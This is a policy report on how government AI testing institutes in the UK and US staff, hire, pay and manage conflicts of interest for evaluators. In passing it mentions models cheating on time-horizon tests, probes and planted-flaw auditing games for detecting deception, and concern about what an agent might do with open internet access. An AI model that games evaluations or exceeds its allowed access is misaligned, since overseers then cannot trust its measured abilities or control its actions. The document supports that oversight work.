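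Companies have reasons to limit access to their models. Output probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and leaked findings about safeguards could help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and letting testers work through a controlled connection, or by inviting them on site. This seems feasible for a few trusted governments, but it takes company staff time, and some of the more advanced privacy tools are still too slow for very large models.

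The UK institute has better access than most outside testers in some respects. Its advertisement mentions access to models before release and to written reasoning from several companies. For work that needs weights, it can use open-weight models, and AISI says that some of the Model Transparency team's research depends on them. Open-weight models are good for developing methods, but researchers have to rebuild and check a probe for each new model. Access agreements can also end for political reasons, which would leave an institute's specialists with only older models to study. For now, the premise that governments will have the access is the weakest of the four.

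### Whether a small institute should hire

A small institute, with perhaps 20 technical staff, could leave interpretability to others. Companies have the model weights, the computing power and many of the leading researchers, and Anthropic staff took part in all the auditing games described here. Universities can develop methods on open-weight models, and much of the material is free. Taylor and colleagues used Goodfire's published sparse autoencoders because training their own would have taken too long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released versions of their tool for popular open models.

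Relying entirely on others for interpretability has drawbacks. A company that interprets its own model's internals is judging its own product, and an institute with no expertise can't tell a sound analysis from an overly optimistic one. For example, "our probe found no sign of deception" sounds reassuring to someone who doesn't know how often probes fail. University researchers are more independent, but they rarely have access to a model before release, and an institute with a week to test it has no time to find and brief them.

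A small institute should therefore hire one or two machine-learning researchers who can retrain models, build simple probes and criticise other people's interpretability claims. The UK advertisement suggests they needn't be interpretability specialists when they arrive, and they could learn through courses and by practising on open-weight models. They would also be useful for elicitation when the institute can't access a model's internals. The institute can leave building new tools to companies, universities and large institutes. If it has only black-box access and no prospect of more, even one full-time interpretability specialist is hard to justify, and a better test designer would probably find more.

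These researchers could also check a company's methods without seeing its newest model's weights, much as an institute can test a red team by planting a flaw for it to find. They could take a set of open-weight models, hide a problem in some of them, and ask the company to identify those models using the same tools it relies on for its own releases.

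## Policy expertise and the balance of skills in a team

In an institute that tests AI models, policy expertise is the ability to connect tests with decisions the government has to make. People with this expertise know which decisions are pending and help researchers frame tests that are relevant to them. They can explain to officials how uncertain a result is, and know how to work with ministers, security agencies and AI companies.

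Knowing about a pending decision means knowing who will make it, by what date and between which options. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, gives examples of the questions officials face in its 2026 estimate of what the US centre should cost. One is at what level of ability an open-weight model becomes an unacceptable biological risk. Another is how far American companies are ahead of Chinese ones, and what that implies for export controls. Each question needs a different test. For export controls, officials need to know the gap between the two countries' models, measured on the same tasks with the same budgets. For biological risk, they need a measure of uplift, so a ranking of models is little help.

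Before designing a test, it helps to ask which result would change the decision. If a minister would do the same thing whether a model scored 40% or 60%, the test may be good science, but it won't help her. The AI Security Institute says on its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, that it wants people who track "what moves decisions" and drop work that doesn't. Taken literally, that would rule out much interpretability research, whose uses are hard to foresee.

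Explaining uncertainty to officials partly means translating statistics into everyday terms. METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a range of 5 to 40 hours. An official who hears only "11 hours" will plan around a figure that sounds more precise than it is. It would be better to say that the model can probably do tasks that take a person somewhere between most of a working day and a full working week, and that its cheating makes even this range doubtful.

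### What the institutes ask of policy staff

The AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead*, an advertisement from March 2026, asks for a "seasoned Whitehall operator" to lead the institute's advice to ministers on AI security. Applicants must be able to grasp technical material quickly and turn it into clear, accurate advice. They also need experience advising ministers or senior officials and a detailed understanding of how British government works. Experience with technical or research organisations is desirable but not required. The strategy team had nine people at the time.

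Part of the job is to remove obstacles to the research. The advertisement mentions recent work on reforms to the Computer Misuse Act, the UK's main law against hacking, and to the rules on testing for explicit material. Researchers who test hacking tools or look for illegal images could presumably break the law, a problem that engineering skills can't solve.

Applicants who reach the second interview prepare a ministerial briefing of at most two pages on a current AI issue. The institute encourages them to use AI, then asks which model they used, how they prompted it and what judgements they made. This is sensible because a language model can write two fluent pages in seconds, and the interviewers can concentrate on whether the candidate chose the right things to say.

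Other policy staff work inside the research teams. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's red team advertised for an adviser to handle requests from the rest of government, decide which to take on, write briefings and present results to non-technical audiences. The adviser would also buy in outside research, from defining the project to managing the contract.

In the US, NIST advertised in February 2026 for a social scientist to manage the centre's partnerships with leading companies. The post required experience negotiating formal agreements, overseeing the drafting of legal documents and settling controversial technical matters. The centre relies on voluntary agreements, so its testers' access to unreleased models depends partly on this person's skill.

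### A correct finding that is no use

Suppose a minister has to decide this month whether companies that sell laboratory chemicals should check their customers more strictly. The institute tells her that the best model answered about 67% of the DualChem questions correctly. The figure is accurate, but she can't base her decision on it because she doesn't know whether the model helps people who couldn't otherwise make a weapon, or whether stricter checks would stop them.

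Better writing wouldn't fix this, because the test measured something irrelevant to her decision. Someone with policy expertise would have had to raise the problem when the team designed the test, perhaps by suggesting that it measure whether models help buyers get past the checks. Once the result is in, the team should tell her that it doesn't bear on her decision and estimate how long a more relevant test would take.

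### A persuasive finding that goes too far

The UK institute found that a model made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus. The finding was only about writing a protocol, and in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with models did no better on the core tasks. A briefing could misleadingly summarise the institute's finding as "AI makes it five times easier for an amateur to build a virus", which a minister would remember and might well act on.

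The opposite briefing, "AI gives novices no real help", would also overstate the evidence, because the trial couldn't establish that. An accurate briefing would say that models help beginners a lot on written tasks, that the laboratory evidence is mixed, and that the trial tested models from mid-2025.

Policy expertise, as defined above, includes explaining uncertainty, so anyone who writes either of the bad briefings lacks part of it. But the writer may sincerely believe the briefing. A writer needs some biology to see how far a protocol is from a virus, and some statistics to see that a trial with no clear effect doesn't rule out a large one. A policy specialist who knows neither subject has to rely on a colleague to catch the mistake.

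The UK institute's selection exercise may not reveal this weakness. According to the advertisement, the briefing tests whether candidates can explain technical details clearly, put the issue in context and structure their advice for senior decision-makers. The advertisement doesn't mention whether they can say how much confidence the evidence justifies, though a good interviewer would ask about this.

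The strategy team also has a conflict of interest, because it advises ministers about risks from AI and also aims to secure the political support the institute needs to operate. Alarming findings attract support more easily than inconclusive ones, so the researchers who produced a result should have a say in how the strategy team presents it.

### Two leaders for one institute

In June 2026 the UK institute advertised for a director and a chief research officer, whom it describes as equal co-leaders. The director leads on policy, national security and operations, and the chief research officer leads on scientific direction, technical capability and research impact.

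The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* job listing includes "a significant body of research work in frontier AI", with a record of original contributions, among its essential criteria. The *Director AISI* listing has a looser technical requirement, either a strong understanding of AI systems and their security risks or a proven ability to acquire technical expertise fast. The director must also have a record of leading a complex, high-profile organisation and of advising ministers or equally senior people on technically demanding issues.

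Both leaders will advise ministers, however. The chief research officer needs credibility with senior government figures, but the advertisement doesn't require government experience. The institute seems to think that a good scientist can learn to advise ministers and a good official can learn enough about AI, but that nobody could acquire a research record after taking the job.

This arrangement lets an institute look for two excellent people instead of one who can do everything. Its weakness is that some decisions fall to both leaders. For example, allowing open internet access in a cyber test affects both test design, which is the chief research officer's responsibility, and risk management, which is the director's. The two need to agree in advance who can stop such a test.

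### The case for technical staff in government

Several researchers argued for technical expertise in government before most of these institutes had hired many people. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) begins its argument with policy documents from the EU, the US and China. Many of the documents' requirements assumed technical methods that didn't exist or didn't work well. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires companies to evaluate the most capable models with state-of-the-art methods, but for many risks nobody had yet built an evaluation.

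Reuel and colleagues say governments need technical people for three kinds of work: choosing priorities, turning them into precise requirements, and enforcing those requirements. In their best example, engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand MCAS, the software involved in the Boeing 737 crashes. They wrongly classed it as low-risk, so it escaped closer scrutiny. Limited resources and pressure from industry also contributed. An official who doesn't understand an AI model could also wrongly class it as low-risk.

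Reuel and colleagues cite American data showing that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government, while more than 65% went into industry. Those figures come from a 2017 survey, so they are weak evidence about the present. Reuel and colleagues also reject the idea that technology alone can solve the problems AI causes, and call for legal, political and social expertise alongside technical skills.

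The research agenda *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support effective governance. Governments have since hired some of the people it called for. By June 2026, over 100 of the UK institute's roughly 200 staff were technical. The US centre has grown less, and IFP puts the centre's funding for the 2026 financial year at about $15 million.

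Technical knowledge doesn't always reach the people who make decisions. According to IFP, the White House had to set up a task force in a hurry when Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, two models that were much better at carrying out cyber-attacks, despite more than a year of warnings that such models were coming. Weeks later, the agency that protects America's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. IFP says that briefings for policymakers are infrequent because too few experts are available to give them, and that they tend to be "high-level and sanitized". IFP is arguing for a bigger budget, so it naturally blames a lack of money, but the same events could also point to a shortage of people who can tell officials what to do about a warning.

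### What the vacancies show

Job advertisements give some evidence of the mix of skills institutes want. The UK institute advertised at least 24 different posts between January and November 2026, and the US centre advertised at least nine between December 2025 and May 2026. The table sorts these posts by the main skill each requires.

| Main skill sought | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
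| Software, platform and security engineering | 7 | 0 |
| AI research, including red-teaming and interpretability | 8 | 2 |
| Measurement and evaluation methods | 0 | 2 |
| Biology, chemistry or hacking | 1 | 3 |
| Policy, strategy, standards, partnerships and management | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 9 |

The UK posts in the last row are the director, the strategy lead, two programme managers and four "strategy and delivery" posts attached to research work. Three of those four appear in the AI Security Institute's *AI Model Evaluations*, its *Strategy and Delivery Adviser* for the cyber team, and its *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* for the team that studies AI's effects on society. NIST's *AI Standards Architect* (2026), one of the two American posts in that row, requires a computer scientist who can also negotiate and draft guidelines.

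The result depends heavily on where and when someone looks. On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute's job board had eight listings, all of them technical. Half were only expressions of interest, which the table leaves out. The institute advertises most of its policy posts on civil service sites, so anyone who counted only its own board would conclude that it wanted no policy staff. By 23 November its careers page had one opening, for an engineer to look after workplace technology. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September, describes six teams, none of which was hiring.

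The count has other limits. It relies on surviving copies of advertisements, some from commercial sites. Built In London's *Jobs at AI Security Institute*, for example, describes five openings without giving their titles, and the table leaves out any of these that might duplicate another post. The two American posts in measurement may be the same job advertised twice. A single advertisement can lead to several hires or to none, and a six-month research assistant counts as much as the director. Many posts need more than one skill, so another person could reasonably sort them differently.

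Vacancies also show what an institute is looking for, which may be quite different from the staff it already has. Posts that are hard to fill stay open longer, so they are easier to find. The strategy lead's post was open to civil servants on loan from other departments, and some policy staff may arrive that way without a public advertisement. The UK institute's staff numbers suggest that up to half its people do non-technical work, compared with the third of its vacancies shown in the last row.

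With those cautions, the mix suggests that the UK institute is building its own tools and research programme, while the US centre wants people who already know a field. None of the UK posts is mainly about measurement. The institute may already employ enough statisticians, or it may expect its researchers to do the statistics themselves. Relying on researchers for this would be risky, because published AI evaluations rarely report uncertainty. The US centre had no post purely for a software engineer, though its Frontier Assessment team wanted someone to build test infrastructure as well as run the tests.

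### Three ways to build a team

An institute could consist mostly of researchers whom the leading companies would be glad to hire. The best argument for this is that only such people can tell when a company is wrong about its own model. They know how companies train models, how much a better scaffold might improve a model's performance, and which claims in a safety report need checking. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) made a similar point, warning that institutions without in-house technical capacity can cede much of their influence over decisions to others. The UK's AI Security Institute comes closest to this design. It tells applicants that its technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

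But researchers of that standard are scarce and expensive, and they may not be interested in the questions a minister has to answer. People who have worked at an AI company may also share its assumptions about what is safe.

A government could instead set up a measurement body and keep specialists on call. Companies already test their own models thoroughly, but they can't offer a comparison in which someone with no stake in the result gives every company's models the same test under the same conditions. IFP's staffing plan for the US centre partly follows this reasoning. It assigns few people to tests of general ability, because industry already does them well, and the centre would develop chemical, biological and nuclear tests with the departments that have the expertise.

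This design works best if tests stay useful for a long time. IFP expects that the centre could run its tests for many years before they need major updates, which would free the engineers who built them for other work. That looks optimistic, since two OpenAI models had beaten the UK institute's hardest simulated network by December 2026. If tests become too easy within months, a measurement body has to permanently keep test-builders who are good at elicitation, and it starts to resemble the institute full of researchers.

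The cheapest option is a small core of experts who commission most of the work from outside. The institute can then use people who would never join the civil service, and stop paying for a speciality when it no longer needs it. IFP kept its staffing estimates low partly because outsiders can do much of the research on backdoors and on resistance to attack. NIST said in December 2025 that the US centre would bring in guest researchers and work with non-profits as well as hire federal staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. DualChem and the RAND trial show that commissioned work can be good.

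But a small core team still has to judge the work it buys. It also needs good suppliers, and Reuel and colleagues found in 2024 that too few organisations could test models independently. Managing contracts also takes staff time, which is why the UK red team wanted an adviser to do it. Even IFP, which is keen on outside work, would spend only a tenth as much on contracts and grants as on staff and overheads.

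Whether an institute hires its own researchers or commissions outside work should depend mainly on how much time it has with a model. An institute that tests models before release may have only days, so it needs its own researchers, even if they are expensive. Slower work, such as a laboratory trial that takes months to plan, is easier to commission. A country that gets models only after their release has much less reason to compete with AI companies for staff, and would probably do better with a few people who are good at measurement and a budget for outside studies.

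Whichever design a government picks, it also has to pay to get the results to people who can use them. IFP's full plan for the US centre would cost $84 million a year, including $52 million for the four main areas of work. Of that $52 million, about a fifth ($10.2 million) would go to distributing findings, shaping international standards and coordinating with industry.

### Whether one person can combine the skills

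The US centre often looks for several skills in one person. NIST's *Senior Cyber Offense Specialist* (2026) requires, at the higher of two grades, expert hacking experience, the ability to judge what a technique means for national security, and experience explaining to senior leaders why it matters. Applicants also needed a current top-secret clearance and had two weeks to apply. NIST's *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations* lists a similar combination, with biology in place of hacking.

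The UK's AI Security Institute tends to divide the work by giving research teams their own strategy and delivery advisers, but it still expects researchers to communicate. A risk-modelling post it advertised in February 2026 required someone who could explain findings to both researchers and policymakers. Its *Research Scientist/Research Engineer*, from 2025, lists 12 selection criteria, two of which are written and verbal communication.

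Size probably explains much of the difference, because a small centre can't afford a separate briefer for every team. When one person has both sets of skills, the specialist who ran the test can answer a minister's follow-up question on the spot. But each extra requirement reduces the number of possible applicants, and a clearance requirement excludes nearly everyone who has spent their career at an AI company. Combining the skills also means that the person who interprets the result may be the only one who checks how the briefing describes it.

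One person can plausibly combine two of these skills, such as hacking and briefing, or biology and test design. But one person is very unlikely to be expert in engineering, statistics, red-teaming, interpretability and policy, so covering all five takes a team. Team members' skills still have to overlap, or mistakes will get through when one specialist passes work to another. Engineers need enough statistics to know why 500 attempts at 50 tasks aren't 500 independent results, and policy staff need enough to ask how wide the margin of error is. The researcher who ran the test should also read the final briefing, after policy staff have shortened it, and be able to hold it back if it claims too much.

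## How institutes recruit evaluators

Government institutes usually have to hire under civil service rules on open competition, grading and pay, which don't suit people whom AI companies also want. For example, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the specialists whom the UK's AI Security Institute hoped to recruit were used to starting a job about a week after applying.

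The Civil Service Commission regulates recruitment to the UK civil service. Its chief executive, Kate Owen, explains in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* that departments have hired on merit since the Northcote–Trevelyan report, a Victorian plan for reforming the service. Parliament made fair and open competition a legal duty in 2010. The duty protects the public from officials who would give jobs to their friends, but such a competition takes far longer than a week.

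Grades limit what an institute can pay. At the AI Security Institute's most senior technical level, the base salary is £74,605, about half of what the institute offers.

The US has similar problems. For most federal jobs, agencies have to rank applicants by score and meet interview quotas, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration.

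### Exceptions and Class Approvals in the UK

Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. A department that wants an exception has to explain why it can't fill the post through a competition and why no existing civil servant has the skills. Departments decide most cases themselves, and the Commission audits their decisions afterwards.

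The Commission must approve some exceptions in advance, including any appointment that lasts more than two years or pays at least the minimum for the second band of the senior civil service, which was £97,000 when Owen wrote in 2024. The Commission can reject the case or shorten the term. The AI Security Institute's three highest technical levels pay £105,000 or more. If the Commission counts the institute's technical allowance as pay, each exception at those levels would normally need its own business case, and the candidate would have to wait for a decision.

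The institute took this problem to the Commission in 2024, and they solved it in stages:

1. The department argued that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills.
2. The institute introduced a demanding assessment process, with several technical and behavioural interviews.
3. The Commission piloted a "Class Approval", which let the institute recruit a small number of people within set limits on the type of role and the way it hired them.
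4. The institute reported regularly on how it used the approval, and the Commission checked that it kept to the conditions.
5. The Commission raised the number of exceptions the department could make, and later extended the approach to other organisations.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) defines a class approval as permission to make several exceptional appointments before the department has identified the people. An institute with a class approval can therefore make an offer to a good candidate without going back to the Commission. A bulk approval covers a group of named individuals, so the department has to find them first.

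The Commission publishes exceptions at the second senior pay band and above, so outsiders can see at least the best-paid appointments. *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* (Owen, 2025) reports that the Commission considered 442 exceptions from January to November 2025, 176 of them at that band or higher. The total was slightly lower than the 453 in the same period of 2024. The pilot therefore hasn't led to an obvious large increase in exceptions, though one class approval can cover many appointments. The Civil Service Commission (2025) reviewed how departments had used their own powers to make exceptions in July and August 2024, and was largely satisfied.

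Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology adviser, says the arrangement helps it compete for "globally sought-after talent". She and the Commission are describing their own work, and the Commission doesn't report how long hiring takes now. Exceptions are also temporary by design, so an institute that relies on them may have to replace good people just as they become most useful. A department that doesn't have to hold an open competition may also hire mainly from its contacts. Published criteria and technical tests reduce that risk, but only among people who hear about the job.

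### Tests, interviews and vetting

The AI Security Institute advertises many of its posts. According to its careers page, technical applicants can expect one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and two to four interviews. Applicants to the misuse red team in September 2026 could face six stages: an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview and a final conversation with senior leaders. The institute would struggle to complete all six stages in a week, even with every approval already in place.

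Non-technical applicants have two to four interviews and sometimes give a presentation or complete a take-home task. They don't have to use the situation, task, action and result format common in civil service interviews, which makes the process less strange to people who have spent their careers in industry.

Under the Commission's rules, the institute publishes its selection criteria. The criteria in the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer*, a 2025 advertisement for the team that works on elicitation, include:

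- choosing research problems;
- writing code efficiently;
- knowledge of how leading models work and how companies train them;
- knowledge of model evaluations and AI safety research;
- the ability to "learn through coaching".

The last item fits the institute's habit of expecting recruits to learn a speciality on the job. The list doesn't include statistics, although an interviewer could ask about it under evaluations. It also omits the judgement needed to foresee what an agent might do with open internet access, and the institute lacked that judgement in July 2026.

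The UK institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work, such as building tests, and sponsor their visas. Staff who do non-technical work, such as writing briefings, have to meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by holding Commonwealth citizenship or the right to live in the UK permanently.

Recruits to the red team must also pass a criminal record check and a basic security check called the Baseline Personnel Security Standard before they start. The institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for a Counter Terrorism Check. That check and the higher Security Check clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Developed Vetting, which gives access to the most sensitive material, usually requires ten years. Someone who moves from San Francisco to London may therefore be able to start work fairly soon but have to wait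 two years before taking on a task that needs clearance.

The institute's approach makes sense for work that needs only basic security checks, such as building scaffolds or testing safeguards with harmless stand-ins for dangerous questions. It works less well for work on weapons, because if few of the best engineers can see classified threat information, somebody with clearance has to turn it into an unclassified test specification, and details will get lost.

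### Applying to the US centre

From 3 to 23 February 2026, the US centre took applications for technical staff on its Frontier Assessment team, which tests American and foreign models and briefs officials (NIST, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, 2026).

NIST used direct-hire authority, which lets agencies skip much of the usual hiring procedure when there is a severe shortage of candidates. The US Office of Personnel Management has allowed agencies to use it for technical AI jobs through 2028, according to the America First Policy Institute. Under this authority, NIST doesn't score or rank applicants or give preference to military veterans. Its human resources office passes everyone who meets the minimum requirements to the official who decides whom to hire.

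Every applicant needs IT-related experience that shows four general competencies: attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. These are as useful on a help desk as they are in evaluation. The specialised experience requirement, which NIST sets separately for each of two grades, is more useful for identifying suitable people.

Applicants for the lower grade, ZP-IV, need a year of experience equivalent to level 12 of the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale. During that year they must have shown a technical understanding of machine learning or software engineering, carried out AI research or built software systems, and contributed to technical projects in a team. Applicants for the higher grade, ZP-V, need a year at the equivalent of level 14, advanced expertise, and experience in designing research methods or technical systems and in leading teams.

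NIST set different requirements for the centre's Agent Security team, asking applicants for expertise in at least one of three areas: building software that tests, runs or trains AI models; research on deep learning or on attacks against AI; and finding or fixing cyber security weaknesses. A skilled hacker with no AI research experience could qualify, which seems right for a team that tries to hijack agents.

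Applicants can't use education to qualify for the Frontier Assessment post, though doctoral research might count as experience because NIST accepts unpaid work. The rule suits self-taught engineers, who are common in AI. But for another of the centre's posts, AI Standards Architect, NIST accepted a doctorate or three years of relevant graduate study in place of experience.

The résumé can't exceed two pages, and NIST doesn't read beyond the second. A researcher with 40 publications has to choose a few and leave room for the dates and weekly hours of each job. Applicants can also answer four optional narrative questions, which NIST doesn't score. Those who do must certify that they wrote their answers without AI. The UK institute, by contrast, encouraged applicants for its strategy lead role to use AI in the briefing exercise.

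NIST does not mention a coding test or research interview in the advertisement, though the hiring official could hold one. Direct hire removes many formal safeguards against a poor choice, so the result depends heavily on whether that official can recognise a good evaluator.

The appointment can last up to four years without another competition. New staff may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which they lose the job unless they receive written certification that keeping them "advances the public interest". They must also pass a drug test and disclose their finances.

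All employees of the centre must be US citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco, according to its careers page. The citizenship rule excludes many of the AI researchers who live in America. It makes security clearance easier to get later, though NIST wanted someone already cleared for the senior hacking post. The UK institute can choose from a much larger pool of technical people, but it can give fewer of them access to classified information.

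### Pay

| Employer or pay scale | Date | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, research scientists and engineers | September 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 |
| Alan Turing Institute, offensive security researcher | June 2026 | £45,505–£51,465 |
| US centre, Member of Technical Staff | February 2026 | $121,785–$197,200 |
| US General Schedule, maximum | 2025 | $195,200 |
| US Executive Schedule, maximum | 2025 | $250,600 |
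| AI companies, median software engineer | 2026 | Over $500,000 |

The UK institute pays a base salary set by grade plus a technical allowance. At the top level, the allowance makes up £70,395 of the £145,000 total. The institute calculates its 28.97% pension contribution on the base salary alone, so it contributes about £21,600 a year at the top level. If it used the total salary, it would contribute about £42,000.

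The total pay range is still £65,000 to £145,000, as in the 2025 advertisement, but base salaries are now higher and allowances lower. At the top level, the institute raised the base by £5,835 and cut the allowance by the same amount. Staff at each level got a slightly larger pension contribution, but inflation has reduced the value of the pay range for new recruits.

Even so, the AI Security Institute pays far more than some other public-sector bodies. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, advertised for a researcher to study how AI changes what hackers can do. The two-year post is part of a government-led laboratory for AI security, and its highest salary is £13,535 below the lowest in the AI Security Institute's range.

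The Turing post also has stricter eligibility rules. Applicants must be eligible for Developed Vetting and give their nationality at birth, any other nationality and where they have lived for the past ten years. Few people combine hacking skill, a working knowledge of AI and ten years of suitable residence, and those who do could probably earn more almost anywhere else. A government that pays staff well at one of its AI testing bodies may simply draw people away from another.

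In the US, the centre's top advertised salary is close to the General Schedule maximum. Agencies can add bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Total pay, including bonuses, normally can't exceed $250,600, but OPM could lift that limit for selected jobs under critical position pay.

The figure for AI companies is the least reliable in the table. The America First Policy Institute took it from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their pay, for a brief in favor of higher government pay. The figure covers software engineers, and company pay often includes shares whose value can change. The brief also mentions a reported offer of up to $1.5 billion from Meta, but such offers have little bearing on the typical evaluator.

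If the figure is roughly right, the median engineer earns about two and a half times the US centre's top advertised salary. The UK institute's top salary is less than half the company figure at any recent exchange rate. Neither institute could close that gap with the bonuses it can offer, so both have to find people who will take a large pay cut.

### What attracts people besides pay

The UK institute offers early access to several companies' models, plenty of computing power and direct contact with the prime minister's office. Researchers can publish, work with outside teams and pursue risky ideas, and they don't have to help sell a product. The careers page also lists at least 25 days of annual leave, flexible working and learning allowances. Early access is probably the institute's most distinctive attraction, because a researcher at one company can't normally compare rival models before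 release.

The US centre describes itself as a "startup within government", and its San Francisco office means some recruits don't have to move across the country. The America First Policy Institute notes that many leading AI researchers choose employers partly for their mission or culture, but that specialists often see government as slow and low in prestige. A large public campaign for the US Tech Force, a programme to place 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for one or two years, may be changing that view. The programme received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. However, expressing interest takes little effort, and the figure doesn't measure how many of those people could test an AI model.

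These attractions also depend on other people's decisions. Companies can withdraw early access, and governments can restrict the freedom to publish that researchers value. The UK institute's careers page quotes two senior scientists praising the institute and now labels both as "former".

Political uncertainty can discourage recruits too. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department dropped Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as its choice to lead the centre, although he was already in the process of joining. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that the department chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, instead. An official said only that the department was moving in a different direction. Other company researchers may well hesitate to resign for a government job that could disappear before they start.

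### Secondment and surge capacity

An institute can borrow people who won't leave their employers for good. The UK institute takes some staff on secondment, meaning they work there for a period and then return to their own organisation. The US centre's Applied Systems team brings in researchers through a National Academies programme, which has application rounds each February and August. These routes suit planned projects but are too slow for emergencies.

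In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, proposes that the US government develop surge capacity, the ability to bring in outside specialists within days or weeks, for example after someone steals a model's weights or uses an AI agent to attack critical infrastructure. The institute argues that the government can't afford to employ hundreds of these specialists permanently, and that those with the most current knowledge mostly work outside government.

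Its proposal starts with an inventory, in which each agency records its employees' technical skills and clearances. The proposed inventory sorts AI security skills into eight categories:

- foundational research and safety engineering;
- model evaluation and red-teaming;
- interactions between several AI agents;
- engineering and hardware;
- defence against adversaries;
- security of applications;
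- data integrity and forensics;
- system safety and risk governance.

Agencies would also record who combines expertise in AI with cyber security or biology, which is important because the eight categories contain no biologists or chemists. Even without a crisis, the US centre could use an inventory to find out which agency has a virologist who can check test questions this month.

The Institute for Law & AI examined the legal routes for bringing in outsiders and found that each of the three most promising routes has a serious limit.

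| Route | Advantage | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The home employer and the agency can share the cost | Excludes people from for-profit companies |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Open to company staff | Can't do work that regular employees already do |
| Schedule A appointment | Allows a wider range of work | No way to share the cost, so specialists may face a large pay cut |

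Even these routes usually take three to six months. A Secret clearance typically adds several months, and a top-secret clearance with access to intelligence can take six months to over a year. These delays affect ordinary hiring as well. In September 2026, the US cyber defence agency had about 250 prospective recruits waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Past drug use can also disqualify people or put them off applying.

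The most ambitious remedy is a national AI reserve corps. Members would get security clearances in advance, train together and serve for short periods, with job protection like that of military reservists. The America First Policy Institute has proposed a similar Tech Force Reserve, whose members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. Cheaper options include paying specialists a retainer and adding emergency clauses to existing contracts.

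A reserve is the only one of these ideas that deals with both the hiring delay and the clearance delay. But if a leading company's model causes the crisis, many of the people who understand the model best will work for that company, which will need them too. They would also be advising the government about their own employer's mistake. A reserve would therefore need enough members from rival companies, universities and non-profits to manage without them, though the rivals' staff would also have an interest in the outcome.

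### A tester who still owns shares

Suppose a researcher with shares in a leading company leaves it to join a government institute, and her first assignment is to test the company's next model. A bad result could reduce the value of her shares. But the institute hired her largely because she knows how the company trains its models and where its safety claims tend to be weak.

In the US, a recruit would have to file a confidential financial disclosure report, form OGE-450, within 30 days of joining and every year after. The America First Policy Institute says that joining government would also mean selling most of their shares in private technology companies. The regulation it cites bars employees from working on matters that would directly affect their own finances, but instead of selling shares they can step aside from those matters or, in some cases, get a waiver.

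The UK has handled a similar conflict one holding at a time. Ian Hogarth, an investor, became chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. Munby (2023), then the top civil servant in the department, told a House of Lords committee that she had reviewed his direct and indirect holdings in detail. She and Hogarth had agreed measures for each one, based on the business and the type of holding. The full agreement remained confidential because it was commercially sensitive. She also wrote that the department's ordinary conflict-of-interest policy applied to everyone appointed to the taskforce.

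The tester would therefore have to declare her shares in the UK too, and the department would have to decide what to do about them. Even if the institute hired her by exception, she would be a civil servant, bound by the Civil Service Code to act with integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. But the public probably wouldn't learn about the shares, because the registers that DSIT (2024) publishes cover board members and people whom ministers appoint directly, including Hogarth, but not ordinary researchers.

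Keeping an evaluator away from her old employer's models doesn't fully remove her conflict of interest, because she could also profit from a damaging report on a competitor. She could influence results without testing any model herself, for example by choosing tasks on which her old company does well. Because there are so few leading companies, a recusal wide enough to remove the conflict would cover most of her job.

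A recruit who owns shares in her old employer could still build sandboxes, or study open-weight models from developers that don't compete closely with it. She should sell the shares before she tests new models or interprets the results. Selling may be difficult if the company isn't publicly traded, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that it is especially unattractive for someone who plans to serve for only a few months. For a short secondment, an institute would do better to pick someone without shares, or let the shareholder explain how the company works while someone else designs and scores the tests.

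A recent British case shows how quickly a conflict of interest can become unmanageable. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder, when he accepted a job at Anthropic. Officials learned of his plans on 31 July 2026, according to McDonald (2026), the minister responsible for ARIA. In August they agreed that he would step aside from decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use ARIA's information to help the company.

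Anthropic's appointment of Clifford became public on 2 September. Two days later, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether some conflicts are too serious to manage through recusal. Clifford resigned on 6 September, saying he didn't want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. Officials added a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic for the handover. Clifford wasn't testing models. An evaluator's conflict could be harder to manage, because a small choice about prompts or token budgets can change a result without anyone noticing.

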